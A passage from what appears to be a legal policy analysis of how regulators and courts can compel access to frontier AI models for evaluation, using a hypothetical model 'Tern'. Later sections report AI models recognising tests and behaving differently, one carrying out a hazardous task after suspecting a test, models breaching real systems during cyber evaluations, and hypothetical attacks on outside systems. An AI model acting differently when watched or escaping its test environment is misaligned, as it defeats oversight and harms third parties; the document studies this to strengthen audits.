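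Northmere may not need *Perlman* if the FTC brings an enforcement proceeding against METR. The resulting order would be final, and Northmere could appeal it if it learned of the case in time and the judge allowed it to join.

### Certified questions

Section 1292(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* lets a trial judge certify an order for early appeal. The judge must state in writing that the order involves a controlling question of law, that there is substantial ground for disagreement about it, and that an immediate appeal may materially advance the end of the litigation. The losing side then has ten days to apply to the appeals court, which may decline. Applying does not pause the lawsuit unless either court orders it.

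The question must be one of law. Severson & Werson, a law firm, describes a case in which the appeals court would not consider whether a company was involved enough in another's business to count as an employer, because that was a question of fact. Whether the hospital's expert needs five or twenty days with Tern is a similar question, so a judge is unlikely to certify it.

A much better question to certify is whether Rule 34's power to "test" electronic information includes running a live model with its safeguards off, because it concerns the meaning of a rule and reasonable judges could disagree about it. In *Mohawk* the U.S. Supreme Court encouraged trial judges to certify privilege rulings that raise new legal questions, and the same advice would suit new legal questions about models.

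The requirement that an appeal bring the case closer to its end is harder to meet, since most disputes about evidence do not affect the main claim. The hospital could argue that it cannot prove negligence without the test, so a ruling either way would lead to a settlement or an early judgment. Northmere could argue that an appeal would save weeks of expert work. But trial judges often refuse to allow such an appeal, as they did in *Mohawk* and the casino's case.

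### Injunctions

Section 1292(a)(1) lets parties appeal, without permission, orders that grant, refuse or change an injunction. Colorado Lawyer (2021) calls these appeals the dominant category of early federal appeals as of right. An order to give access to a model resembles an injunction because it requires a company to act, and the company can be held in contempt if it refuses.

*Ryan* is a serious obstacle to that argument. Ryan had said that Kenyan law forbade him to remove some of the records without an official's consent. The judge told him to ask for consent and, if he did not get it, to let American agents inspect and copy the records in Kenya. The Ninth Circuit treated this as an injunction. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the judge had only explained what a good-faith effort to obey the subpoena would involve. An order to let an expert test Tern in Northmere's data centre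 is more demanding, but it would still be part of discovery, and a court would probably follow *Ryan*.

An access order can be appealed immediately, however, if access is the remedy sought in the lawsuit. Suppose an attorney general sues Northmere over its claims about safety testing, and a federal judge temporarily orders an independent evaluation before Northmere releases its model. Northmere could appeal at once, as could the attorney general if the judge refused the request. The FTC used the same right to appeal after a judge barred it from enforcing its demand to Media Matters.

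### Mandamus

Mandamus is an order from an appeals court telling a trial judge to correct a serious error. Under *Cheney v. United States District Court* (2004), the applicant must have no other adequate way to get relief and must show that its right to the order is "clear and indisputable". The appeals court must also consider the order appropriate in the circumstances. An ordinary mistake about relevance does not qualify. Mohawk also sought mandamus, but the Eleventh Circuit found no clear abuse of discretion.

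Yet one of the closest precedents for model access came from mandamus, which Ford used to overturn the order giving a crash victim access to its databases. That order also set no limits on the search. If a judge let the hospital's expert explore Tern freely without first asking whether Northmere's transcripts would answer the question, that order would risk being overturned too.

An order for live access would be much harder to overturn if the trial judge explained why the transcripts were insufficient, limited the test and protected the prompts. If the judge is careless, mandamus is a real possibility. Mandamus offers Northmere little against an order to produce written evaluation results, because trial judges routinely order companies to produce relevant records.

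### Appealing after handing over the results

An appeal does not normally suspend the order, so a developer may have to comply while the appeal is pending. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities asked a federal judge to enforce their summons against a state court clerk for two tapes of conversations between Church officials and their lawyers. The clerk held the tapes because of another lawsuit. The Church joined the case to object. It lost, appealed and failed to get the order suspended, so the clerk handed over copies. The appeals court then dismissed the case as moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer make any difference.

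The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A court could not make the officials forget what they had learned, but it could order them to return or destroy the copies, and that partial remedy was enough for the appeal to continue. The opinion cites several appeals over FTC demands that could continue after compliance for the same reason. In one, over a civil investigative demand, the court could have ordered the FTC to return the material and destroy any records derived from it.

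Northmere could therefore give the FTC its evaluation results under protest and still appeal. If it won, it could recover the files and have the agency's copies destroyed. This remedy would be more effective for a copy of the weights, because an official cannot memorise them. It would be least effective after a week of live testing, because the FTC could destroy its prompts, Tern's answers and its notes, but its staff would remember that a particular prompt had got past the filters.

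The justices left undecided whether a court that orders documents returned could also forbid the government to use what it had learned from them. At least one appeals court has said it could stop the FTC from using documents in a hearing. A developer that complies under protest should ask for that restriction in its appeal, since it often matters more than getting the documents back.

### How closely the appeals court looks

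A right to appeal is less useful if the higher court defers to the trial judge. In *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), a woman lost her job after she returned from maternity leave and failed a physical evaluation, according to Willamette Law Online. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates discrimination at work, subpoenaed identifying details about other people who had taken the test. The trial judge refused to enforce the subpoenas because he thought the details were irrelevant. The Ninth Circuit reviewed the question without deferring to him and reversed his decision.

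In *McLane Co. v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2017, Justia), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court should overturn a decision on enforcing an EEOC subpoena only if the trial judge abused his discretion, and it sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. A reasonable decision therefore stands even if the appeals court would have made a different one. The Court noted that appeals courts had long reviewed decisions on agency subpoenas in general this way, so the standard very probably applies to the FTC. Most such disputes concern relevance and burden, which depend heavily on the facts.

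Even under a deferential standard, an appeals court can reverse a trial judge's mistake about the law. Midpage's *McLane Co. v. Equal Emp't Opportunity Comm'n* (2017) lists an earlier Supreme Court decision on this point among the case's authorities. The Ninth Circuit later ruled for the EEOC again under the new deferential standard, because the trial judge had misunderstood how little relevance the law requires.

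This distinction should shape an appeal about a model. If Northmere argues that the FTC does not need all 40,000 pages of transcripts and the trial judge disagrees, it will probably lose on appeal too. If it argues that the FTC Act does not authorise live testing at all, the appeals court will decide the question for itself. Similarly, the FTC has a weaker appeal if the trial judge refuses access because the test would be too burdensome than if the judge rules that the law never allows it.

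### State courts

State attorneys general usually enforce their subpoenas and state AI laws in their own courts, where the federal rules on appeals do not apply. In Illinois, contempt is a much easier route to appeal. Under Illinois Supreme Court Rule 304(b)(5), anyone held in contempt, including a party held in civil contempt, can immediately appeal a contempt order that imposes a fine or other penalty.

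Illinois lawyers sometimes ask for a "friendly" contempt order so that they can appeal before final judgment. Suppose the attorney general sued Northmere for having no audit, and the judge ordered it to produce Tern's unredacted evaluation results. Northmere could respectfully decline and ask the judge to fine it $100. Once fined, it would have 30 days to appeal, and the appeals court would review the production order as well as the fine. If Northmere had acted in good faith, the court might cancel the fine even while upholding the order. The judge does not have to agree to the request, and could instead set a daily fine large enough to make Northmere reconsider.

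Illinois Rule 307 allows immediate appeals over injunctions. In *In re A Minor* (1989), the state's highest court let a newspaper use this rule to appeal an order not to publish a child's name. The court added that orders regulating only the procedure of a lawsuit are not injunctions, so the rule would normally not cover discovery orders. If a judge forbade an evaluator to publish its findings on Tern, the evaluator could therefore appeal immediately, but Northmere could not use the rule to appeal an order to disclose those findings.

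New York allows early appeals much more freely than the federal courts. Section 5701 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) gives a right to appeal an order that decides a formal motion and affects a "substantial right", and many discovery orders qualify. Northmere would have 30 days to appeal after receiving formal notice of the order. If the judge gave the order informally, for example at a conference with the lawyers, Northmere would first have to file a motion asking the judge to withdraw it. The state's attorney general can also appeal if a judge refuses access.

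Appeals over subpoenas can also move fairly quickly in New York. When Donald Trump appealed the order to testify in the attorney general's investigation, the appeals court upheld it 98 days after the judge made it. That is still longer than the eight weeks before Tern's launch.

California treats subpoenas much as the federal system does. In *Dana Point Safe Harbor Collective v. Superior Court* (2010), a judge ordered medical marijuana dispensaries to comply with a city council's subpoenas for their records. The California Supreme Court held that the dispensaries could appeal because the order completed a separate court proceeding and so counted as a final judgment. The same reasoning should cover the attorney general's investigative subpoenas, which also lead to a separate proceeding. OpenAI could therefore appeal if a judge ordered it to comply with the subpoena from California's attorney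 general.

California restricts appeals more strictly during a lawsuit. A party generally cannot appeal a discovery order, and cannot appeal a contempt judgment. It can only ask a higher court for a writ, an order similar to mandamus, which the court may refuse without explanation. If a judge let the Raine family's expert test GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to seek a writ or wait until the end of the case to appeal.

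### Unredacted evaluation results, route by route

The table shows how the ordinary rules apply if each authority or litigant wins an order for the same file, the unredacted results of Tern's evaluation. "The loser" also covers the side that sought the results, if the judge refuses them.

| Route | Who can appeal | When | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC enforcement proceeding against Northmere | The loser | At once, within 60 days | Northmere may have to hand over the results during the appeal |
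| FTC enforcement proceeding against METR | The loser, and probably Northmere if it has joined the case | At once, within 60 days | METR may comply before Northmere can act |
| Hospital's federal lawsuit, if Northmere obeys | The loser of the case | After final judgment | A new trial cannot restore secrecy |
| Same lawsuit, civil contempt | Northmere | Usually after final judgment | Daily fines add up with no early appeal |
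| Same lawsuit, criminal contempt | Northmere | At once | The punishment stands if the appeal fails |
| Same lawsuit, collateral order doctrine | Almost certainly nobody | Not before judgment | Northmere wastes time and money |
| Same lawsuit, certified question | The loser, if both courts agree | Application within ten days of the order | The order usually stays in force |
| Same lawsuit, injunction appeal | Probably nobody, because this is discovery | Not before judgment | Northmere wastes time and money |
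| Same lawsuit, mandamus | The loser can petition | Promptly after the order | The court will probably refuse |
| Hospital's federal subpoena to METR | METR after contempt, but probably not Northmere under *Perlman* | At once after contempt | METR may prefer to comply |
| Illinois lawsuit | Northmere, after contempt with a penalty | Within 30 days | The judge may set a large fine |
| New York lawsuit or subpoena case | The loser, if the order decides a formal motion | Within 30 days of formal notice | The order usually stays in force |
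| California subpoena case | The loser | At once, normally within 60 days of formal notice | The appeal may outlast the eight weeks before launch |
| California lawsuit | Nobody as of right, but the loser can seek a writ | Promptly after the order | The court may refuse without giving reasons |

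## Which reasons for refusing access hold up?

Most objections to model access can get a developer safeguards but don't entitle it to refuse. The main exception is legal privilege, which can allow a developer to withhold particular documents from a regulator or the other side in a lawsuit. Suppose Northmere has launched its model Tern in the EU and faces three demands at once: the Commission wants to evaluate Tern, the FTC wants the records of the hospital break-in, and the hospital wants its expert to run Tern again.

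### Trade secrets

Northmere's test results and training methods are valuable partly because competitors don't know them, and nobody can undo a leak. EU law addresses this risk by placing duties on those who receive the information. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the European Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission's implementing regulation extends these duties to independent experts.

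In competition law, the EU courts settled long ago that companies cannot withhold information from the Commission because it is confidential. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979), the Court of Justice held that because the Commission has a duty of secrecy, it can collect data "on the widest possible scale" and companies cannot prevent it. In return, the Commission may not use evidence against a company if it cannot disclose that evidence and the company's defence would suffer. A headnote on Lexploria adds that a company cannot cite business secrets to refuse a document the Commission has ordered it to hand over. The headnote appears to be from *SEP* (1994), in which Dutch electricity producers feared that a gas contract would reach the Dutch state, which part-owned a rival supplier. They had to produce the contract, but the Commission had to hear their objections before passing it on.

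US law gives trade secrets no absolute privilege either, as the Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979). The hospital's expert would work under a protective order. The FTC must keep material it obtains through a civil investigative demand confidential, and a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime.

Developers have a better objection to publication than to access. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to protect. xAI made a similar argument against AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal found xAI's claims too general because the company had not shown how its datasets differed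 from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

Northmere therefore needs to identify each secret and explain how a competitor could use it. In EU fining proceedings, the Commission can set a deadline for Northmere to do this document by document. If Northmere misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

### Theft of the weights

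The security objection is stronger because a theft would harm the public as well as Northmere. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* cites experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by training it further on a few harmful examples. Anyone who stole Tern's weights could probably do the same. Access without the weights also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who studies a developer's safety classifiers learns how to get around them, and that one who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another.

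Evaluators can reduce the first risk by testing the model without taking it away. Under one proposal in *Black-Box Access*, they get full access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and then submit those tests to be run on the real one. They can also work at the developer's premises. The paper compares such visits to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outsiders escorts and accounts that expire automatically, and banning wireless connections on their devices. To stop know-how from spreading, Northmere could ask for what Brundage and colleagues call a clean team, whose members see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions.

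*Black-Box Access* also argues that employees may spread more know-how than auditors do, because developers regularly hire from one another. Northmere chooses its employees, however, but it may have little say over an evaluator the Commission appoints.

Some technical requests remain hard to judge because a small subset of the weights may reveal almost nothing, while certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. The paper therefore calls for a process to settle objections to specific requests. In a US lawsuit, a judge or special master can settle them. The EU's implementing regulation has no equivalent for technical requests, so Northmere would have to persuade the AI Office or go to the General Court.

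### Legal privilege

If every test a lawyer commissioned could become evidence against the company, lawyers might advise companies to test less. US law has protections that address this concern. *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) protects employees' communications with company lawyers when the purpose is legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Northmere could withhold an engineer's memo to its lawyers about the break-in, but would still have to disclose what Tern did. Work-product protection separately covers documents prepared because of expected litigation.

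The Capital One ruling shows how a company can lose that protection. Before its data breach, the bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, the bank's lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, and the bank shared Mandiant's report on the breach with about 50 employees and four regulators. The court concluded that Mandiant would have written a similar report even without a lawsuit. In 2015 another federal court mostly upheld the protection for the retailer Target, which had run two investigations of its breach, one for ordinary business purposes and another to help its lawyers.

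Northmere could copy Target by having its safety team investigate the break-in and its lawyers commission a separate analysis. Privilege would probably not cover Tern's routine safety tests, even if lawyers directed them, because Northmere would have run them anyway, especially those required by law or the company's own framework. Volunteering the lawyers' analysis to the FTC would be risky. Most federal appeals courts hold that voluntary disclosure to a regulator gives up the privilege against everyone else, so the hospital could then demand the analysis too. If a judge wrongly rejected Northmere's privilege claim in the hospital's lawsuit, the company would normally have to wait until final judgment to appeal.

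EU legal privilege is narrower. Under *AM&S* (1982), it covers only communications that serve the client's rights of defence and are with an independent lawyer entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. The leading judgment on in-house lawyers is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010). Commission officials investigating suspected anti-competitive practices had examined documents at the company's British premises, including emails with its in-house lawyer. The Court held that privilege did not protect the emails because an employed lawyer is less independent of the client than an outside one.

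The Court confined its ruling to competition law, but Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010) reads it as covering all EU investigations. That reading is broader than the judgment, though the Court's reasoning about independence would apply equally well to the AI Act. National authorities apply their own privilege rules in competition cases, and some extend privilege to in-house lawyers, according to WilmerHale's *No legal privilege in EU competition law investigations for in-house lawyers*. This helps Northmere little, because the Commission itself enforces the rules on models.

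The *AM&S* rule also excludes advice from Northmere's American law firm, unless the firm's lawyers can practise in Europe. A memo from that firm could be privileged in San Francisco but available to the Commission. If Northmere wants candid advice about an access decision, it should ask an independent European lawyer.

### Self-incrimination

Northmere may object that the Commission wants it to supply the evidence for its own fine. *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)* gives companies limited help. In that 1989 case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not force a chemical company to give answers that might amount to admitting an infringement. One improper question asked for details of every step the company had taken to support price initiatives, which assumed that it had taken part in price-fixing.

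In a case published by BAILII, the Court of First Instance refused to extend this into an absolute right of silence. Companies must still answer factual questions and provide documents, even if the information helps prove an infringement, according to the EU competition rule quoted in a legal opinion on Climate Case Chart (2015). By analogy, the AI Office could ask Northmere how often Tern had attacked outside systems, but not why Northmere had unlawfully concealed those attacks, because any direct answer would admit the unlawful concealment. An evaluation raises less difficulty than either question because it does not require the company to make any statement about its conduct.

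American companies cannot refuse access on the ground of self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the Fifth Amendment's protection does not cover corporations. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds company records must also produce them, even if they incriminate him.

People can still refuse to testify against themselves. A Northmere executive questioned by the FTC could decline to answer if she reasonably feared prosecution, though in a civil case a judge or jury may draw conclusions from her silence. In the EU, *DB v Consob* (2021) recognised a similar right to silence for individuals facing punitive administrative sanctions.

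### Unreasonable search

The Fourth Amendment protects companies from unreasonable searches, but a subpoena usually satisfies it if the request is relevant, specific and open to review by a judge. An official who wanted to enter Northmere's data centre without its consent would probably need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business turned away a safety inspector. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant, but held that he could get one under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a violation. Northmere could therefore delay an inspection that Congress had authorised, but probably not prevent it.

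If courts regarded frontier AI as a closely regulated industry, officials might not need a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Supreme Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries, all extensively regulated, and refused to add hotels. Frontier AI is dangerous enough to be compared to mining, one of the four, but no similar set of federal rules governs it yet. The comparison would be stronger if Congress adopted a detailed licensing and inspection scheme.

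EU law also protects companies from arbitrary intrusion. Under the rules on competition inspections summarised in a headnote on CVCE, officials may choose which rooms to enter and ask to see documents. While a company is cooperating, they may not use force or search without management's permission. If it resists, they may search with the help of national authorities. The AI Act gives the Commission no inspection power over models, so Northmere would have to object to an access decision mainly on grounds of proportionality.

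### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Northmere could argue that a duty to publish its safety tests forces it to describe its product as dangerous, using a framework chosen by officials. Whether that argument succeeds depends partly on how strictly a court reviews the law. A law usually fails strict scrutiny. To survive intermediate scrutiny, it must directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. Courts apply a more lenient test to some factual, uncontroversial disclosures.

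*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces much of Judge Bernal's decision on AB 2013. He treated the training-data summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help consumers choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He refused to suspend the law but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because a fuller record might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers.

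xAI wants strict scrutiny on appeal, while California wants the most lenient test. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for the company could affect California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported.

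Nine days earlier, the same court, the Ninth Circuit, had issued a ruling on climate disclosures that may matter more for safety evaluations. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California could require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but probably could not require them to report emissions by suppliers and customers or publish assessments of climate risk. The court considered those assessments subjective predictions on a politically contested topic.

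By analogy, a state could more safely require Northmere to publish how often Tern attacked outside systems in its tests than to predict the chance of a catastrophe. The ruling's reasoning could therefore threaten laws that require developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. A state could answer that Northmere's assessment concerns the product it sells, whereas the climate reports covered future legislation and reputational harm. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes that the ruling was preliminary and came from a divided panel. The ruling also does not bind federal courts in Illinois or New York.

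This objection is much weaker against a confidential demand for existing test results, because courts do not normally treat handing over records as compelled speech. A demand for a new opinion can be unconstitutional even if the answer stays confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on possible harm to children and give them to the state on request. It held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the state would keep the reports confidential.

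Live access requires even less speech from the developer, because the hospital's expert would write the prompts and Northmere would not have to publish or endorse Tern's answers. In the EU, Northmere would probably do no better by invoking fundamental rights. In *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), the General Court rejected a challenge to the duties of very large online platforms, which include giving approved researchers access to data. The court accepted that such access interferes with the company's rights but found the interference justified.

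### Burden and proportionality

An evaluation can require more work from a developer than the evaluators see. Engineers must build a secure environment, answer questions and supply computing power, perhaps during the busiest weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may lack staff with the right experience. They suggest appointing one liaison and using standard terms, so that each evaluation does not need a new negotiation. They also infer from companies' voluntary evaluations that the benefits may outweigh the burden, but companies tend to volunteer for tests whose scope they can accept.

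In the EU, objections about the burden of providing access mainly concern proportionality and time. Northmere can ask for an extension, and the Commission may invite it to propose another way of sharing real-time information. In the United States, burden is a stronger objection to the hospital's discovery requests than to an agency's demand.

A developer that objects to the burden of providing access should support its objection with numbers. If building an environment for the hospital's expert would take four engineers three weeks, Northmere can say so and offer an existing one instead. A judge can weigh that work against what the test might show. A developer can more easily resist repeated demands as too burdensome, provided it can show that an earlier evaluation answered the same question.

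### Data and staff abroad

The location of Northmere's computers and staff in California would be a weak reason for refusing a European regulator access, given the Act's worldwide reach and the order in *Nuctech*. Evaluators can also work remotely, and the Commission can send the company written questions to learn what its staff know.

American courts take a similar view of evidence held in Europe. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sued two French aircraft makers, which said French law forbade them to hand over evidence. The Supreme Court held that the trial court could still order them to hand it over. In deciding whether to do so, the judge should consider how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether other sources exist and each country's interests.

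Northmere would have its strongest case for refusing if the request covered European customers' conversations stored in Ireland, because Article 48 of the EU's data protection law restricts transfers made solely on a foreign court's orders. Northmere should offer to remove personal data, as OpenAI did with its sample of conversations, before claiming it cannot comply. A US court generally cannot subpoena a British engineer who lives in London and is not a party to the case, but it can require Northmere to prepare another witness to explain her work.

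### Access that weakens the test

A developer can also agree to a test and then make it unreliable, deliberately or not. *Black-Box Access* made much of this argument in 2024. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so their queries can reveal failures but not rule them out. Evaluators also cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of its filters, and a developer that knows the tests can change the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

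Suppose Tern attacks an outside system once in every 1,000 runs. If a rate limit allows the hospital's expert only 500 independent runs, the chance of seeing no attack is 0.999^500, or about 61%. With 5,000 runs, it falls below 1%. Seeing no attack in 500 runs would show only that the true rate was below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Charnock and colleagues also warn that rate limits may prevent statistically significant results.

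*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box tests. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that these tests work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It also claims that their results reflect how a system would behave in practice, which looks too confident now that models can sometimes recognise a test (evaluation awareness).

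In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, write that frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested. Their benchmark measures how reliably models do this and how easily they can identify particular benchmarks. Needham and colleagues studied the phenomenon in 2025. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extends this work to 37 open models in eight experiments, and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

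*SayDo* (2026), which tests models controlling simulated robots, gives an example of how suspecting a test may affect a model's behavior. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to follow the instruction, and carried out the hazardous task.

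Evaluators also need more than a model's final answer. In the study, OpenAI's GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for the researchers to judge how often the models suspected they were being tested. A model's internal activations might provide further evidence, though methods for reading them are imperfect. Deeper access therefore makes a favourable result more credible, but doesn't prove that the model is safe.

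The table lists common restrictions and the rules that could help. The US entries are inferences from ordinary discovery rules.

| Restriction | Effect on the test | EU access decision | US lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate limit | Evaluators may miss rare failures | Can set minimum speeds | Judge can fix the number of runs |
| Safeguards left on | Evaluators cannot see what happens if filters fail | Can require employee-level access | Judge can order a run without filters if relevant |
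| Different model version | Results may not apply to the model in question | Can specify the model and its components | Judge can require the version that caused the harm |
| Logs of test prompts | The developer can prepare for the test | Can require it to switch off logging | Protective order can bar it from reading prompts |
| Hidden reasoning | Evaluators may not notice that the model suspects a test | Can include access to the model's internal state | Judge can order production of reasoning records |

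The EU's rule against constraints that materially impede an evaluation covers all of these restrictions, but it applies only to access decisions. Private evaluators depend on their contracts and, if the developer has signed it, the Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that what counts as "appropriate" access under the Code should depend on the risk. They would accept black-box access for a minor update, but want access to some model internals after a significant jump in capability. They reserve full access for the largest advances, or for when a release depends on the results.

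### Incidents during testing

Developers raise a serious concern when they say that testing can itself cause harm. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Help Net Security does not identify who made the mistake, so its account does not show whether outside testers are more careless than developers. OpenAI's models also attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

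Adding testers still creates more environments that someone can misconfigure, and testers often want a model without the safeguards that might stop an attack. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack. A victim might also sue Northmere, even if an outside evaluator had left the network open.

These risks could justify postponing a cyber test until someone has checked that the environment is isolated, but they would not justify withholding records or refusing a test that gives Tern no tools or network connection. Northmere could ask the Commission or a judge to require simulated targets, an agreed way to stop the model, and immediate notice of any escape. It could also ask the evaluator for insurance.

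Logging is harder to settle because the records that would help Northmere investigate an escape could also reveal the test prompts. The evaluator could keep a complete log and give a sealed copy to the AI Office or a court-appointed expert, who could open it if Tern escaped.

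## Can a regulator or court act before the dispute is decided?

A regulator or judge can sometimes stop a developer from releasing or training a model before the dispute is decided. The authority usually has to show that waiting would risk serious harm, and a refused audit is not enough by itself to show this. The European Commission has given itself such a power over models, and Florida has asked a judge to use one against OpenAI. Neither is known to have led to an order.

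### The Commission's emergency power

The European Commission can order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose AI model under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation. These measures can include keeping the model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach it has not yet fully proved.

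EU competition law sets stricter conditions. The damage must be irreparable as well as serious, and the Commission must limit its order to a specified period, which it can renew. Article 5(3) does not mention irreparable damage or a time limit. A court would probably still expect a time limit, because an open-ended ban is hard to describe as interim.

The timing in Article 5(3) is also odd, because it applies "before opening proceedings", whereas the EU's laws on large online platforms allow interim measures only as part of proceedings. Under a literal reading, the Commission would lose its power to order interim measures on the day it opened a case that could lead to a fine. The drafters may have meant "even before", but the Commission would be safer ordering any interim measure against OpenAI or Anthropic before it opens the proceedings it is reportedly planning.

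A provider that disobeyed an interim measure might also escape a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act lists the conduct the Commission can fine, and breaching an interim measure is not on the list. The Commission could try to present the measure as a request under Article 93, which a provider can be fined for ignoring, but it would then have to meet that article's conditions too.

### Can an implementing regulation create this power?

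The AI Act does not give the Commission a general power to order interim measures against models. The implementing regulation relies on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fining proceedings. A temporary ban on a product is neither an evaluation nor a safeguard for a company facing a fine. The implementing regulation's recitals explain its other main provisions but do not mention interim measures.

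Northmere could therefore argue that the Commission has added a power to the Act, and that an implementing regulation cannot do this. In *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders because they involved coercive powers that only the legislature could grant. Northmere could also argue that lawmakers wrote interim measures into the EU's competition regulation, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which suggests they left them out of this Act deliberately.

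The Commission's best support for acting before a final decision is *Camera Care* (1980). A camera shop had complained that the manufacturer Hasselblad refused to supply it. The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them if they were indispensable, because the Commission's final decision might otherwise come too late to be effective. The Commission could make the same argument about an AI model that will be on sale long before an investigation ends.

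*Ford* (1984) limits that argument. The Commission had ordered Ford's German company to resume supplying right-hand-drive cars to German dealers while it investigated. The Court annulled the order because the Commission could not have imposed the same duty in its final decision. That reasoning would help Northmere, because proceedings under Article 101 can end only in a fine. But Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, so a temporary restriction resembles something the Commission can eventually demand.

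A court could rule for either side. Northmere's objection here is stronger than its objection to the regulation's list of access rights, because access to weights at least falls within a power to demand access to a model. An interim measure would bind Northmere, so it could probably sue at once and ask the President of the General Court to suspend the measure.

### Would a refusal of access be enough?

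Suppose the Commission has ordered Northmere to open Tern for evaluation, Northmere has refused, and the launch is a few weeks away. If the Act covers Tern, the refusal is itself an infringement, so the Commission can easily make a prima facie finding. The Commission will find it harder to establish an urgent risk of serious damage, because the refusal keeps it from learning what Tern can do and doesn't show that Tern is dangerous.

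To show serious damage, the Commission should rely on evidence other than the refusal itself, such as a qualified alert from the scientific panel or the records of Tern's break-in at the hospital. The refusal would then explain why the Commission could not check that evidence by a milder method. The Commission might instead argue that any refusal damages effective supervision, which is one of the public interests the Act protects. But if a court accepted this, every refusal would justify a ban, and the requirement of serious damage would have little meaning.

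The measure should also match the problem. The Commission could forbid Northmere from launching Tern in the EU until evaluators had been given access to it for 20 business days. Northmere could end the restriction by providing that access, which makes the order easier to defend than a ban of fixed length. But if Tern is unreleased and the Act does not yet cover it, Northmere may not have broken any rule by refusing. The power to keep a model off the market would then be weakest just before a launch, when the Commission would most want to use it.

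Italy's data protection authority has gone further under a different law. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely unsatisfactory, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. This is probably the closest example of an uncooperative answer leading to an interim measure against an AI company. But the EU's data protection law expressly lets regulators temporarily ban processing, and the authority already knew people in Italy were using the service.

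### Preliminary injunctions in the United States

US regulators usually need a court order to act before a dispute is decided. One such order is a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking one in federal court must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. Environmental groups had sought to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because it could injure whales. They lost, mainly because the Court found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed their interest in the whales.

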